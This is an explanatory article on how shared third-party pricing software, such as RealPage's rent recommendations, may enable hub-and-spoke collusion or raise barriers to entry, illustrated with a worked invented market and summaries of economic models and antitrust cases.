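# Market concentration and algorithmic pricing: shared pricing software, collusion and barriers to entry

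## How competitors come to use the same pricing software

A pricing algorithm is software that uses data on demand, costs and rivals to set or recommend a price. Some firms write their own, but many others license one from an outside provider whose customers often include their direct competitors. Economists, courts and competition authorities disagree about whether a widely shared algorithm can raise prices the way a cartel does, perhaps without any agreement among the firms that use it. They also disagree about whether pricing algorithms help established firms keep newcomers out.

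### From shared data to a daily rent

In the United States, for example, the manager of a large apartment building opens a program every morning and finds a recommended rent for each floor plan, or group of similar apartments. The manager accepts the recommendation, keeps the previous day's rent or enters a different one. Managers of competing buildings nearby may be getting recommendations from the same program.

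The US Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), an antitrust complaint against the software company RealPage and six large landlords, describes this routine in detail. These are allegations, though much of the detail comes from RealPage's own training and sales material. A separate suit by renters ended in court-approved settlements of nearly $360 million, as Strupp reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

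Each landlord first agreed to send RealPage records of individual leases, updated every night, showing the rent after discounts, the length of the lease, the features of the flat, and how many people had visited or applied. Outsiders can see little of this data. For example, landlords do not publish what they charge tenants who renew.

RealPage then trained a model on millions of leases to estimate how supply and demand respond to price, much as a statistician fits the coefficients of a regression. The company applied the same estimates to clients across the country and redid them three or four times a year.

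Each night the software combined those estimates with the building's own figures. It forecast vacancies and applications, checked whether leasing was on track, and estimated how many leases the building would win or lose at each possible rent. If rents at competing buildings had risen, it could also recommend an increase even when the building's own supply and demand were in balance.

Clients decided whether to accept RealPage's price recommendations, but RealPage made accepting them easier than rejecting them. A manager could accept many recommendations at once, but had to reject them one by one and give a written business reason, which went to a RealPage adviser. Clients could also switch on automatic acceptance, which by default allowed changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week.

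Between 2017 and mid-2023, landlords set 40–50% of final prices for new leases within 1% of the software's recommendation, and more than 85% within 5%. For a recommended rent of $2,000, that means within $20 and $100 respectively. The Department of Justice reads the 85% figure as a sign that the software influenced rents, which is plausible, but a competent manager working without it might often choose a rent within $100 of the recommendation too. The figures show that landlords used the recommendations, but not what they would have charged without them.

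### Why firms outsource their prices

The economist Harrington (2026) writes in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* that the same sequence (share data, train, recommend, accept or override) recurs in other industries. He gives three reasons why a firm would rather buy an algorithm than build one. A provider has data from many clients and markets. It can afford a staff of data scientists and economists. It can also spread development costs over all its licensees, and so profit from improvements that would cost a single hotel chain more than they earned it.

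Prices used to depend on the judgement of employees who knew the local market, and a firm could not easily hand that knowledge to a contractor. *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition* (Harrington, 2020) points out that once prices depend mostly on records in a database, the firm can send the contractor the database.

Outside companies supply pricing software to competing hotels, petrol stations, apartment landlords and equipment rental firms, and to American health insurers negotiating what to pay doctors and hospitals outside their networks. Online retail is another large user. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at sellers on Amazon's marketplace for its working paper *Pricing algorithms* (2018), and heard that those with more than $1 million in annual revenue could not manage their many products without automatic repricing. Some of the software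 they bought only followed simple rules, such as matching the cheapest rival. One provider claimed to use machine learning to weigh a higher price against the resulting loss of sales.

### A market in numbers

A small invented market makes the economics easier to follow. Several firms sell similar but not identical products. Each one sells

q = a − 2p + P

units per period, where p is its own price, P is the average price of its rivals and a is the strength of demand, which averages 100. Raising its own price by a dollar costs a firm two sales. If its rivals raise theirs by a dollar, it gains one. Each unit costs 10 to supply, so profit is (p − 10) × q.

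A firm maximises its own profit by charging p = (a + 20 + P)/4. If a is 100 and rivals charge 40, the formula gives 40. So when every firm charges 40, no firm can gain by changing its price alone, and each sells 60 units and earns 1,800. This is the competitive benchmark, meaning the prices firms would set if each, with the same information, maximised only its own profit.

The software is worth paying for because demand varies. Suppose a is 130 in half of all periods and 70 in the rest, and a firm cannot tell in advance which is coming. It charges 40 throughout and still averages a profit of 1,800. If it buys an algorithm that predicts a correctly while its rivals stay at 40, it charges 47.50 when demand is strong and 32.50 when demand is weak. Its average profit rises to about 1,913, a gain of 6%, even if no rival buys the software.

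Plaintiffs in several American cases have argued that a firm would hand over confidential data only if it knew its competitors were doing the same. Harrington thinks this is probably wrong, because a provider's skill with data is worth paying for whether or not rivals sign up. The example supports his reasoning but does not show what landlords actually wanted. A firm can value the provider's skill and also want its competitors to use the software, and the Department of Justice quotes one landlord's executive telling investors in 2021 that things went better when competitors "all use revenue management".

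Suppose a is 100 again and the firms can act as one. If they all charge the same price p, each sells 100 − p, and their combined profit is highest at a price of 55, called the joint-profit price. Each firm then sells 45 units and earns 2,025. Any price above the competitive benchmark is supracompetitive. At the joint-profit price, customers pay 37.5% more than at the benchmark and buy a quarter less, while each firm earns 12.5% more.

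| Situation | Own price | Rivals' price | Units sold | Own profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone competes | 40 | 40 | 60 | 1,800 |
| Everyone charges the joint-profit price | 55 | 55 | 45 | 2,025 |
| One firm undercuts the others | 43.75 | 55 | 67.5 | 2,278 |
| One firm raises its price alone | 55 | 40 | 30 | 1,350 |

Firms find it hard to reach a price of 55 and even harder to stay there. A firm that raises its price alone, hoping the others will follow, gives up 450 in every period that they don't. The firms therefore need some way to coordinate, and they need to do it again whenever demand changes, because the joint-profit price changes too. It is 70 when a is 130 and 40 when a is 70. A traditional cartel would have to keep meeting or telephoning to reset the price, and would risk getting caught each time.

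Once every firm charges 55, each can earn more by undercutting the others. Its most profitable price is then 43.75, which earns it 2,278, or 253 more than staying at 55. If there are only two firms, the one still charging 55 sells 33.75 units and earns 1,519, less than it would have earned under open competition.

The victim may not know what happened, because it directly sees only that its own sales have dropped from 45 to 33.75. Its sales would have dropped by the same amount if its rival had stayed loyal and a had fallen from 100 to 88.75. The CMA noted that cartels can break down when a seller mistakes a slack period for cheating. Sellers therefore need to learn what their rivals really charge, which is easy when the price is on a sign outside a petrol station but difficult when a discount is agreed in a leasing office.

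Monitoring is worth doing because it lets firms punish cheating. If the other firms go back to 40 permanently once they discover a cheat, the cheat gains 253 once and loses 225 in every later period. If δ is the value a firm puts today on a dollar of next period's profit, cheating is unprofitable when δ is at least 0.53. If discovery takes three periods, the cheat gains 253 three times, and only firms with a δ of at least 0.81 will refrain from cheating.

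Speed helps a cartel. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly rich governments, modelled the extreme case in a mathematical annex to *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017). If every firm can see every price and the delay before retaliation shrinks towards zero, collusion is always sustainable, however many firms there are. The paper adds that collusion is still not inevitable. The firms have to reach the high price first, and each may prefer to stay outside the cartel and benefit from the high price the others maintain.

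### Collusion with and without an agreement

The OECD uses "collusion" to mean coordination among competitors that raises their profits above what they would earn by competing. Explicit collusion relies on a written or spoken agreement. The CMA describes a British case in which people at two sellers of posters and frames, Trod and GB eye, made an ordinary price-fixing agreement not to undercut each other on Amazon and set new repricing software to carry it out.

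In tacit collusion, firms keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. For example, two petrol stations on facing corners may charge the same high price. Each owner knows that the other would match a cut within the hour, so neither cuts, even if they have never spoken. Competition law in most countries prohibits agreements to keep prices high but not high prices themselves, so the owners have generally broken no law.

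A shared provider fits neither category neatly. Each client signs a contract with the provider and none with its competitors, but the same provider advises them all. Lawyers call a cartel with this structure hub-and-spoke, because competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a common trading partner (the hub). The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke applied the idea to pricing software in 2015. The OECD adopted it from them in 2017, warning of coordination that is, "willingly or not, caused by competitors using the same" hub.

 

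A year later the CMA judged that hub-and-spoke was "likely to present the most immediate risk" among the ways algorithms might bring about tacit coordination. It required only that enough firms adopt the same pricing model, without any advanced artificial intelligence. According to Harrington, the German Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, thought in 2018 that a software provider might even welcome a collusive effect, since software that raises profits is easier to sell.

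The CMA wrote its paper in response to an existing debate about algorithms in online markets. The official warnings, too, rested mostly on theory. The CMA had spoken to only two firms that sold pricing services, and it had doubts of its own. A client using the same software as its competitors is still tempted to undercut them, as in the third row of the table, where it can override the recommended price of 55 and charge 43.75. The regulator worried more about firms that hand over their pricing decisions entirely to a common intermediary. In those cases, it would want to know how much of the market had done so, whether the algorithm used competitors' private data, and whether its goal was to maximize the clients' joint profit.

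### Rivals who stop competing, newcomers who stay out

High profits attract new firms, which pull prices down if they can enter. A market where each firm earns 2,025 attracts outsiders who would have ignored one where each earned 1,800. Collusion therefore seldom lasts without barriers to entry. A barrier to entry is either a cost or disadvantage that a newcomer bears and the established firm does not, or an expected response from established firms that makes entry unprofitable. A long history of customer data could be a barrier of the first kind, and a credible threat of an immediate price war is one of the second.

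Algorithms might strengthen or weaken barriers to entry. The OECD observed that established firms can use real-time data to spot a new competitor early, then buy it or respond aggressively, but that the growing supply of online data also tells potential entrants more about a market before they invest. It judged the overall effect ambiguous. Personalised prices could also help or hinder entry. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Marty and Warin (2025) describe how a newcomer can use individual coupons to lure loyal customers away from an established firm, but they also warn of predatory pricing aimed at narrow groups of buyers.

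A single dominant firm could use its own pricing software to keep newcomers out, so this concern does not depend on a shared provider. Collusion and exclusion also affect prices differently. Rivals that have stopped competing charge too much, and a sudden price cut suggests that their arrangement is failing. An established firm trying to keep a newcomer out may charge very little, for a while or to certain customers, so a price cut could be either ordinary competition or an attempt to exclude the newcomer.

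## Collusion organised through a shared software provider

In hub-and-spoke collusion, the competitors don't have to talk to one another, and the hub's conversations with each of them can look like ordinary business. *Hub and Spoke Arrangements*, a background note by the OECD's staff, says the main challenge for competition authorities is working out when a legitimate exchange between a supplier and a retailer becomes coordination among the retailers. Lawyers call the agreement among the competitors the rim.

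### Cinemas, toys and bread

The first American case dates from 1939. *Hub-and-Spoke Cartels* (Clark, Horstmann and Houde, 2024) describes how a cinema operator that showed new films coordinated the film distributors to limit competition from cinemas that showed the same films later. The Department of Justice later won a similar case against Apple and five book publishers over the price of e-books.

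The toy retailer Toys "R" Us organised a boycott in the same way. Saravia and Gilbert (2026), in *Analyzing Economic Incentives in "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracies*, describe how warehouse clubs were taking its customers with prices sometimes 25% lower. The retailer persuaded toy manufacturers to limit what they sold to the clubs. A manufacturer that did this alone would have lost the clubs' business to its competitors, and according to the Federal Trade Commission many joined only on condition that their competitors did too. Toys "R" Us assured each of them that their competitors would join.

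Hubs can raise shop prices as well. Clark and colleagues found that an alleged cartel in Canadian bread increased inflation by about 50%, with collusion at both ends of the supply chain. They found such cartels hard to explain at first, because a firm that helps its suppliers collude raises its own costs.

*Hub-and-Spoke Cartels* (Garrod, Harrington and Olczak, 2021), a book covering sixteen cases, is the standard account of how a hub helps competitors collude. When the hub is a manufacturer and the spokes are shops, the manufacturer can suggest a retail price so the shops don't have to agree on one. Its sales staff visit the shops anyway and can see whether the shelf price matches. If a shop undercuts the suggested price, the manufacturer can delay the shop's next delivery or refuse to supply it.

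### Why pricing software suits the job

Harrington argues that a pricing provider can do all of this better than a manufacturer can. A suggested retail price is hard to change from day to day, whereas software can raise and lower its recommendations with demand. In the invented market, the price that maximises the shops' joint profit is 70 when demand is strong (a = 130) and 40 when it is weak (a = 70). If a manufacturer suggested 55 all year, the shops would earn 2,025 on average instead of the 2,250 they could earn with the right price in each period.

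The provider is also better placed to detect cheating. Clients send it their actual prices as part of the service, and a client that sent false ones would get worse recommendations. Harrington expects monitoring to be close to perfect, so a client that cheated would have little time to profit before being caught.

Finally, the provider can cut off a client that ignores its recommendations. The client then has to go back to setting prices without the forecasts.

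Collusion through a third party doesn't strictly require software. The European Commission prosecuted AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consulting firm, for passing sensitive information among members of several industrial cartels and recommending prices and market shares to them. Unlike AC-Treuhand, a provider of pricing software has a product that an honest firm would need to set its own prices, and the usefulness of that product affects how high a collusive price the provider can sustain.

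### A more useful algorithm supports a higher price

Harrington models collusion through a shared software provider in *Hub-and-Spoke Collusion with a Third-Party Pricing Algorithm*, an article for the *Journal of Industrial Economics*. In his model, the provider and its clients have an agreement, and the provider designs the algorithm to maximise the clients' combined profit. The only constraint is that each client must prefer using the software to leaving. Clients that use the software always charge the price it recommends.

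In the invented market, suppose that there are many firms, that all of them use the software and that it costs nothing. The provider picks an average price, m, and lets the price move with demand. The best it can do for its clients is to add 50 cents for every unit by which demand exceeds its average of 100, and take off 50 cents for every unit by which demand falls short. If demand alternates between 130 and 70, clients charge 15 more than m in strong periods and sell 15 more units than they do on average. In weak periods they charge 15 less and sell 15 fewer. These changes raise average profit by 15 × 15 = 225. In general, a client earns

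(m − 10)(100 − m) + σ²/4

where σ is the standard deviation of a, a measure of how much demand varies. It is 30 in this case.

A firm that leaves no longer knows whether demand is strong or weak, so it charges one price all the time. It can still take advantage of its rivals' high prices. Its best price is (120 + m)/4, well below m if m is high, and it earns (80 + m)²/8.

Clients stay as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second. A little algebra reduces this condition to

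m ≤ 40 + 0.47σ

so each extra unit of variation in demand lets the provider add another 47 cents to the average price. The competitive benchmark is 40 however much demand varies. If every firm had the same forecasts and used them only for its own profit, prices would move up and down with demand but would still average 40.

| Standard deviation of demand (σ) | Highest average price clients will accept | Best price for a firm that leaves | Profit, whether it stays or leaves |
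|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 1,800 |
| 15 | 47.1 | 41.8 | 2,018 |
| 30 | 54.1 | 43.5 | 2,249 |

When demand never changes, the software is useless and can't sustain a markup, because any firm could leave and undercut the others without losing anything. When σ is 30, the forecasts are valuable enough to hold the average price at 54.1, just below the joint-profit price of 55. If σ rose above about 32, the provider could hold the average price at 55 and would have no reason to raise it further.

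The zero in the first row is partly due to the assumption that a firm's only punishment for leaving is losing the software. This assumption isolates what the software adds, but ordinary cartels also threaten a price war. With that threat, sufficiently patient firms could sustain a high price even if the software were worthless.

Accurate forecasts complicate the work of competition authorities, because they give firms an innocent reason to sign up with a provider but also make a cartel more profitable and harder to leave. If a company has nothing useful to offer and competitors still pay it to recommend prices, they are probably paying for coordination. Fisher (2025), writing for the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, doubts many of the benefits that defenders of pricing algorithms claim for them. In Harrington's model, though, a provider that offers real benefits can sustain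 a higher markup, so proof of those benefits would not clear it.

### Hiding strong demand from the clients

Harrington assumes that clients follow every recommendation. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, drop that assumption and ask how much a colluding provider should tell clients who are free to undercut each other.

In the model, firms sell identical products, so the firm with the lowest price gets every customer. Only the software provider can see how strong demand is. In each period it gives all the firms the same information and recommends a price. If any firm undercuts that price, a permanent price war follows and all the firms earn nothing. A firm therefore weighs the whole market's profit today against its share of the cartel's profit in every later period. The temptation to undercut is greatest when demand is strong, because the whole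 market's profit today is then largest.

Rotemberg and Saloner concluded in 1986 that a cartel has to cut its price in a boom to make cheating less attractive. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that a shared software provider can do better by hiding how strong the boom is. When demand is below some cutoff, the provider tells firms its exact level. When demand is above the cutoff, it tells them only that, and recommends the price that suits average demand across those strong periods.

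Suppose ten firms face a market that buys s − p units at the lowest price p. Production costs nothing, s is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120, and each firm values a dollar of next period's profit at 91.5 cents today. A monopolist would charge half of s. The provider's best cutoff is 100. When s is 90, the provider tells the firms its value and recommends a price of 45. When s is above 100, the provider withholds its value and recommends 55, which is half of 110, the average of the values above the cutoff.

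If s is 102, the firms charge 55, although a monopolist would charge only 51. They lose a little profit, but the provider needs to group these moderate periods with peak ones to keep firms from guessing that demand is at its peak. If s is 120, the firms also charge 55. If the provider had told them the truth, the cartel could have prevented cheating only by cutting the price to about 34. Customers pay more on average when the provider hides information, and they never pay less.

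More accurate forecasts increase the cartel's profit here too, though for a different reason from Harrington's. They make future collusion more valuable, so a firm has more to lose by cheating today. Greater accuracy also leaves customers worse off on average when demand is uncertain, as in this example, but they can gain when the firms' costs are uncertain, because a better-informed cartel passes on more of the falls in cost.

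Some cartels have hidden information from their own members without using software. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention a European graphite cartel whose members passed around a calculator and secretly typed in their sales, so that each learned only the total. A ring of Japanese building contractors collected the detailed plans for its largest project from the firms invited to bid, which made it harder for those firms to estimate the cost and undercut the chosen winner.

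RealPage also withholds detailed data from its clients, but the documented reason is the antitrust risk of sharing it, and Sugaya and Wolitzky have no direct evidence that the company meant to discourage undercutting. Their result about hiding information also depends on the type of market. If products differ and demand is linear, as in the invented market with the benchmark price of 40, the provider does best by revealing everything.

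### What has to be true for this to work

Both models start with a provider that is already trying to maximise its clients' combined profit. For a real provider to do the work of a cartel organiser, five things have to hold:

1. Clients mostly charge the prices that the provider recommends.
2. The provider's clients make up enough of the market.
3. The provider gains from keeping their prices high.
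4. It notices when a client undercuts, and can make undercutting unprofitable.
5. Each client expects the others to go along.

A client can gain by overriding the recommended price. Suppose σ is 30 and the average recommended price is 54.1. The client can work out from the recommendation whether demand is strong or weak, and then undercut the others. When demand is strong, it charges about 55 while the others charge 69. When demand is weak, it charges 32 while they charge 39. This raises its average profit from 2,249 to 2,502.

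The provider could threaten to cut this client off, but at an average price of 54.1 the threat would not deter it, since a firm without the software also earns 2,249. The provider has to lower the price until being cut off would reduce a client's profit. The price must fall to about 53 if firms value next period's dollar at 90 cents, and to about 49 if they value it at 50 cents. The freedom to override therefore reduces the markup in this example without eliminating it, and makes little difference when firms are patient.

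A provider can also make its recommendations tedious to override, as the Department of Justice says RealPage did. Sugaya and Wolitzky quote a client in the complaint who described the design as "almost like we made it hard to do anything but" accept. In their model, making overriding harder has the same effect as reducing the temptation to cheat. Frequent price changes can also make overriding impractical. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, note that a landlord has time to consider a recommended rent and replace it, while a petrol station that changes its price several times a day may have to let the software set it.

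A more serious objection is that some repricing software companies supply only a template, and each online seller decides whether to make it aggressive or accommodating. Harrington and Ortner note that in this case the software company does not determine how hard its clients compete. The company could try to monitor the settings and drop clients who choose aggressive ones, but there would have to be evidence that it did. Competitors' purchase of the same product is weak evidence of coordination if each can set it to undercut the others.

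**Firms outside the arrangement.** If only half of the firms in the invented market use the software, the clients' most profitable average price falls from 55 to 46, because at 55 they would lose too many sales to the other half. The firms outside then charge about 41. If only a quarter use it, the clients' most profitable average price is below 43, barely above the competitive benchmark.

Outsiders benefit when the provider's clients keep prices high, without having to do the same. With half of the firms in the arrangement and σ at 30, a client earns about 2,001 and an outsider 1,904, so the clients stay. If σ is 15, the forecasts are worth less, and a client charging an average of 46 would earn 1,889, less than the outsider. The provider would have to lower the average price to about 45 to keep its clients.

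Harrington (2024) derived the same pattern in general form in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, showing that if firms coordinate their decisions to adopt, the price that adopters charge rises with the adoption rate. Harrington discloses that a defendant in the American hotel litigation retained him after he had begun the study. Sugaya and Wolitzky leave non-adopters out of their model, which they call its most important mismatch with RealPage, since many landlords do not use such software. Their model fits best in the local markets where RealPage's clients are large and numerous.

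**What the provider gains**

The hubs in older cases usually benefited from the collusion. Toys "R" Us weakened its cheaper competitors. Saravia and Gilbert describe two other cases, neither of which reached trial. In one, an insurance broker allegedly earned commissions from the insurers whose bids it helped to rig. In the other, the insulation contractor Masco allegedly organised a price increase among its own suppliers because they promised to charge its competitors even more.

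A software company that charges a flat subscription gets no direct share of its clients' higher profits. Saravia and Gilbert, who are economic consultants, conclude that it has only a weak incentive to organise a cartel. In the invented market, a higher markup even reduces the fee that clients would pay. When σ is 30, a client would pay up to 225 per period for software that averaged the competitive price of 40. It would pay about 112 if the average were 50, and nothing at 54.1, because at that price it would do just as well by leaving. A provider that acts alone and earns only fees therefore has good reason to leave out the markup.

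An agreement changes this calculation. At an average price of 50 and a fee of 112, each client keeps about 2,112, compared with 1,800 in a market where nobody has the software. The provider and its clients both do well, so they could agree on a division like this. The objection therefore applies to the claim that a provider would organise collusion on its own initiative. It is much weaker against the claim that clients paid a provider to do so. Supporting that claim requires evidence about the contract and what the parties said to one another.

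**Rival providers.** A client that can buy equally good forecasts elsewhere loses nothing when its provider cuts it off, so the sustainable markup in the invented market falls to zero. Saravia and Gilbert add that a firm choosing between providers will pick whichever promises the most profit, which rewards software that undercuts a cartel price. *The Role of Secondary Algorithmic Tacit Collusion in Achieving Market Alignment* (2024) disputes the common assumption that competition among several pricing hubs keeps the sellers competing too. The question has been partly hypothetical for American apartments, because RealPage bought a competing product in 2017 and, according to Sugaya and Wolitzky, has more than 80% of the market for algorithmic pricing of apartment buildings.

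A software provider learns its clients' prices automatically, but it needs another way to monitor firms that do not use its software. According to the government complaint, RealPage's staff made more than 50,000 telephone calls a month to landlords, including some who did not use its pricing software, to ask about rents, discounts and vacancies.

Detecting that a client has undercut is useful only if the provider is willing to act. In Harrington and Ortner's model, each firm is so small that the provider loses nothing by dropping it. Real clients can be much larger. In 445 American postcode areas, five or fewer landlords manage most of the apartments in multifamily buildings, and a provider that expelled one of them might lose a good part of its local revenue. Saravia and Gilbert raise the same doubt about Toys "R" Us, which could not easily have stopped selling the most popular toys. The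 threat of exclusion is much less believable against a national company with tens of thousands of apartments than against a small landlord.

A firm can gain from accurate forecasts even if no competitor buys them, but it cannot gain from software with a large built-in markup if it is the only user. If one firm in the invented market adopts the algorithm whose prices average 54.1 while all the others keep charging 40, its average profit drops from 1,800 to about 1,400. No firm would accept that for long unless it expected its competitors to use the algorithm too.

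A provider can create this expectation by telling each client what the others are doing, as Toys "R" Us did with the manufacturers. According to the complaint, RealPage often told clients and prospective clients that "a rising tide raises all ships", and one of its vice presidents said there was a greater good in everybody succeeding than in competing in a way that kept the industry down. This is much closer to a cartel organiser's message than a promise of better forecasts would be, but it is still a sales slogan and does not show that the landlords who heard it relied on one another.

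Harrington thinks evidence of such reliance will be harder to find in pricing software cases than in older ones. A toy manufacturer that keeps discussing retail prices with competing shops arouses suspicion, but a pricing provider is paid to discuss prices with its clients. American courts are still working out what plaintiffs must show. Mayer Brown's *Algorithmic Price Fixing After Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) reports that an appeals court revived a suit against Atlantic City casino hotels after a trial judge had dismissed it for lacking a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves.

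## A shared provider without an agreement among its customers

A provider may have no understanding with its clients about prices. It designs an algorithm and sells it for a flat fee, and each firm decides alone whether to buy it. The provider might still design the software to set high prices if that brought in more licence income.

### An algorithm that competes against itself

A firm that writes its own pricing software wants to win customers from its competitors. A provider has to consider that those competitors may use its software too, in which case the algorithm "might compete against itself". If the provider made the algorithm less aggressive, clients in the same market would take fewer customers from one another and earn more, and the provider could perhaps charge them all a higher fee.

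Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, tested this intuition in a model with two firms and one provider. The provider chooses an algorithm and a fee, and each firm then decides independently whether to buy. A firm that buys always charges the algorithm's price. A firm that doesn't buy cannot tell strong demand from weak, so it charges the same price in both. If demand varies enough, the provider's best algorithm has the same average price as the firms would have chosen themselves, but its prices respond more strongly to demand.

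Suppose again that demand (a) in the invented market is 130 in half of all periods and 70 in the rest. If every firm had accurate forecasts and used them only for its own profit, they would all charge 50 when demand is strong and 30 when it is weak. If they all followed a provider that maximises its licence income, they would charge 55 and 25, and the average price would still be 40.

A cartel would charge 70 and 40, so the provider's prices vary by as much as a cartel's but average 15 less. The price of 55 is still supracompetitive when firms charge it.

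### Why a markup reduces the fee

The most a firm will pay for the software is its profit with it minus the profit it would make as the only firm without it. The table shows how this difference depends on the average price when prices move 15 above and below that average.

| Average price | Profit with the software, before the fee | Profit of a firm that goes without | Highest fee |
|---|---|---|---|
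| 35 | 1,850 | 1,653 | 197 |
| 40 | 2,025 | 1,800 | 225 |
| 45 | 2,150 | 1,953 | 197 |
| 50 | 2,225 | 2,113 | 112 |

If the provider raises the average from 40 to 50, its clients each earn 200 more, but a firm without the software earns 313 more because it can undercut them. The increase therefore weakens the incentive to use the software.

Bigger price swings don't have this drawback. A firm without the software charges one price all the time, so only its rivals' average price affects its expected profit. If the provider copied the competitive prices of 50 and 30, its clients would earn 2,000 and pay up to 200 for the software. At prices of 55 and 25, which have the same average, clients would earn 25 more, and the provider could add all of it to the fee.

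This argument assumes that clients know what they would earn without the software. In the model they see the algorithm before they buy it, whereas real providers keep theirs secret. A client might instead compare its profit with the 1,800 it earned before anyone had the software. At an average price of 55 it would now earn 2,250, and might value the software at 450. A provider with such clients would earn most by building the full joint-profit price into its algorithm. The result is therefore least likely to hold where firms judge software by comparing their profits before and after buying it.

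Because of competition law, Harrington also excludes fees tied to clients' profits and algorithms that behave differently when a competitor is using them too. With either arrangement, a provider could act much like a cartel manager. In a later article, *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, Harrington accepts that a provider may sometimes want to recommend supracompetitive prices without its clients' support or even their knowledge.

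### Clients that can override the price

Harrington and Ortner extended the model to many small firms that can ignore a recommended price. A defendant in litigation retained Harrington, but he and Ortner state that nobody connected with that litigation funded or reviewed the study. Harrington had already reached the main result in the 2022 article, which *Management Science* accepted in October 2021, a year before the earliest of the American lawsuits that he and Ortner list.

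In the invented market, a client that is told to charge 55 when demand is strong would do better to charge 51.25. When demand is weak and the recommendation is 25, it would do better to charge 28.75. Either change earns it about 28 more in that period. If the fee is 225, the threat of losing the software won't deter it from doing so, because it keeps 1,800 with or without the software.

The provider therefore has to make the swings smaller and leave its clients some of the gain. How much it has to reduce the swings and share the gain depends on how much clients value future profits.

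| Value today of a dollar of next period's profit | Price when demand is strong | Price when demand is weak | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.00 | 30.00 | 200 |
| 0.50 | 52.35 | 27.65 | 212 |
| 0.90 | 54.44 | 25.56 | 222 |
| Almost 1 | 55.00 | 25.00 | 225 |

The average price is 40 in every row, so the freedom to override limits only the swings.

The price swings also grow as more firms adopt the software. If half of the firms use it and always follow it, the provider's prices are 50 and 30, close to the 48.57 and 31.43 that the same firms would choose independently. If all firms use it, the provider's high price is 5 above what they would choose independently, and its low price is 5 below.

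If only one firm charged 55 and 25, it would earn 1,800, the same as without the software, so it will pay 225 only if it expects its competitors to sign up. Even a provider with no plan to raise average prices therefore has a reason to tell potential clients that their competitors are joining, and Harrington and Ortner suggest that it might use marketing to create that expectation. Such sales talk is thus weaker evidence of a cartel than it first appears. The average price that adopters charge is more informative. It rises with the adoption rate when firms coordinate, but Harrington (2024) showed that it does not when they adopt independently.

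In the model, clients follow every recommendation, but apartment landlords who used RealPage often did not. Harrington and Ortner say that economists still need a theory in which firms accept some recommendations and reject others. They also leave open what happens when several providers compete.

### Who gains and who loses from bigger swings

Customers can be worse off even when the average price stays the same, because they buy more when demand is strong and the price is high. Economists measure how well customers do by consumer surplus, the difference between what customers are willing to pay and what they pay. The averages per firm and period in the invented market are as follows.

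| | No software | Each firm designs its own | One provider, clients always comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus | 2,250 | 2,000 | 1,913 |
| Firm's profit after the fee | 1,800 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Provider's income | 0 | 0 | 225 |
| Total | 4,050 | 4,000 | 3,938 |

The middle column excludes a firm's cost of writing its own software. Most of the harm to customers comes from firms' ability to follow demand at all, which costs customers 250. When firms share a provider, customers lose about 87 more.

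Customers who buy when demand is weak gain, paying 25 instead of 30, while those who buy when it is strong pay 55 instead of 50. In a housing market, a tenant who can wait for a quiet month would benefit, and one who has to move in the busy season would pay more.

The provider takes the whole gain from the software, so the firms do no better than they did before it existed. If the firms can override the provider's prices, they keep a little of the gain, about 6 per period when they value next period's dollar at 50 cents.

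Harrington found that outsourcing does more harm when the firms' products are more alike. Suppose a firm loses three sales instead of two when it raises its price by a dollar, and gains two instead of one when its rivals do. Independent firms would then charge 40 and 25, because closer competition keeps prices closer to costs. A shared provider would still move its price by 15 in each direction from the midpoint of 32.50, to 47.50 and 17.50.

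### Sharing data about competitors' demand

A shared provider may also know how much demand each client's competitors face. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal (2026), in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, separated the effect of this knowledge from that of a common designer. They compared algorithms that can respond to a rival's demand with algorithms that can respond only to the firm's own.

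Sharing the data makes prices more sensitive to both firms' demand and more likely to move together. It harms customers whoever designs the algorithm, but more so when a common provider does. Total welfare, which counts both firms' gains and customers' losses, rises with sharing when firms design their algorithms independently but falls when a common provider designs them.

The same reversal appears in the invented market. Suppose it has two hotels, and each hotel's demand is either 130 or 70, independently of the other's. The table shows what a hotel charges.

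| Own demand | Rival's demand | No sharing | Sharing, independent design | Sharing, common provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 47.50 | 50 | 55 |
| Strong | Weak | 47.50 | 46 | 45 |
| Weak | Strong | 32.50 | 34 | 35 |
| Weak | Weak | 32.50 | 30 | 25 |

With independent design, sharing costs customers 38.50 per period on average and earns the two hotels 47, a net gain of 8.50. There is a gain because the hotels' prices are closer together when one is busy and the other quiet, so fewer customers choose the hotel they like less just to save money. With a common provider, prices are closer still in those periods, but they swing much further when both hotels are busy or both are quiet. Customers lose 112.50 and the hotels and provider together gain 75, a net loss of 37.50.

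Without shared data, the provider would choose the same prices the hotels would choose themselves, so in this example a common provider does harm only by combining their data. That would not be true if the hotels' demand tended to rise and fall together, because each hotel's demand would then be evidence about its rival's.

### Platforms that take a share of sales

Online marketplaces often recommend prices to their sellers, and they usually earn a percentage of sales instead of a licence fee. If a marketplace could set every price in the invented market, with a at 100, it would choose 50, the price that maximises total revenue. This is 10 above the competitive benchmark, but 5 below the joint-profit price because the marketplace doesn't pay the sellers' costs.

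A marketplace that can only recommend prices has less power. *Algorithm Design Meets Information Design* (Hickok, 2024) models a marketplace that knows more about demand than its sellers do and chooses how much of this knowledge its recommendations reveal. Hickok proved that the marketplace does best by revealing everything, whether the sellers compete or collude, rather than recommending the same price for several levels of demand to steer sellers towards the prices it prefers. Hickok also proved that revealing everything is at least as bad for customers as any other way of designing the recommendations.

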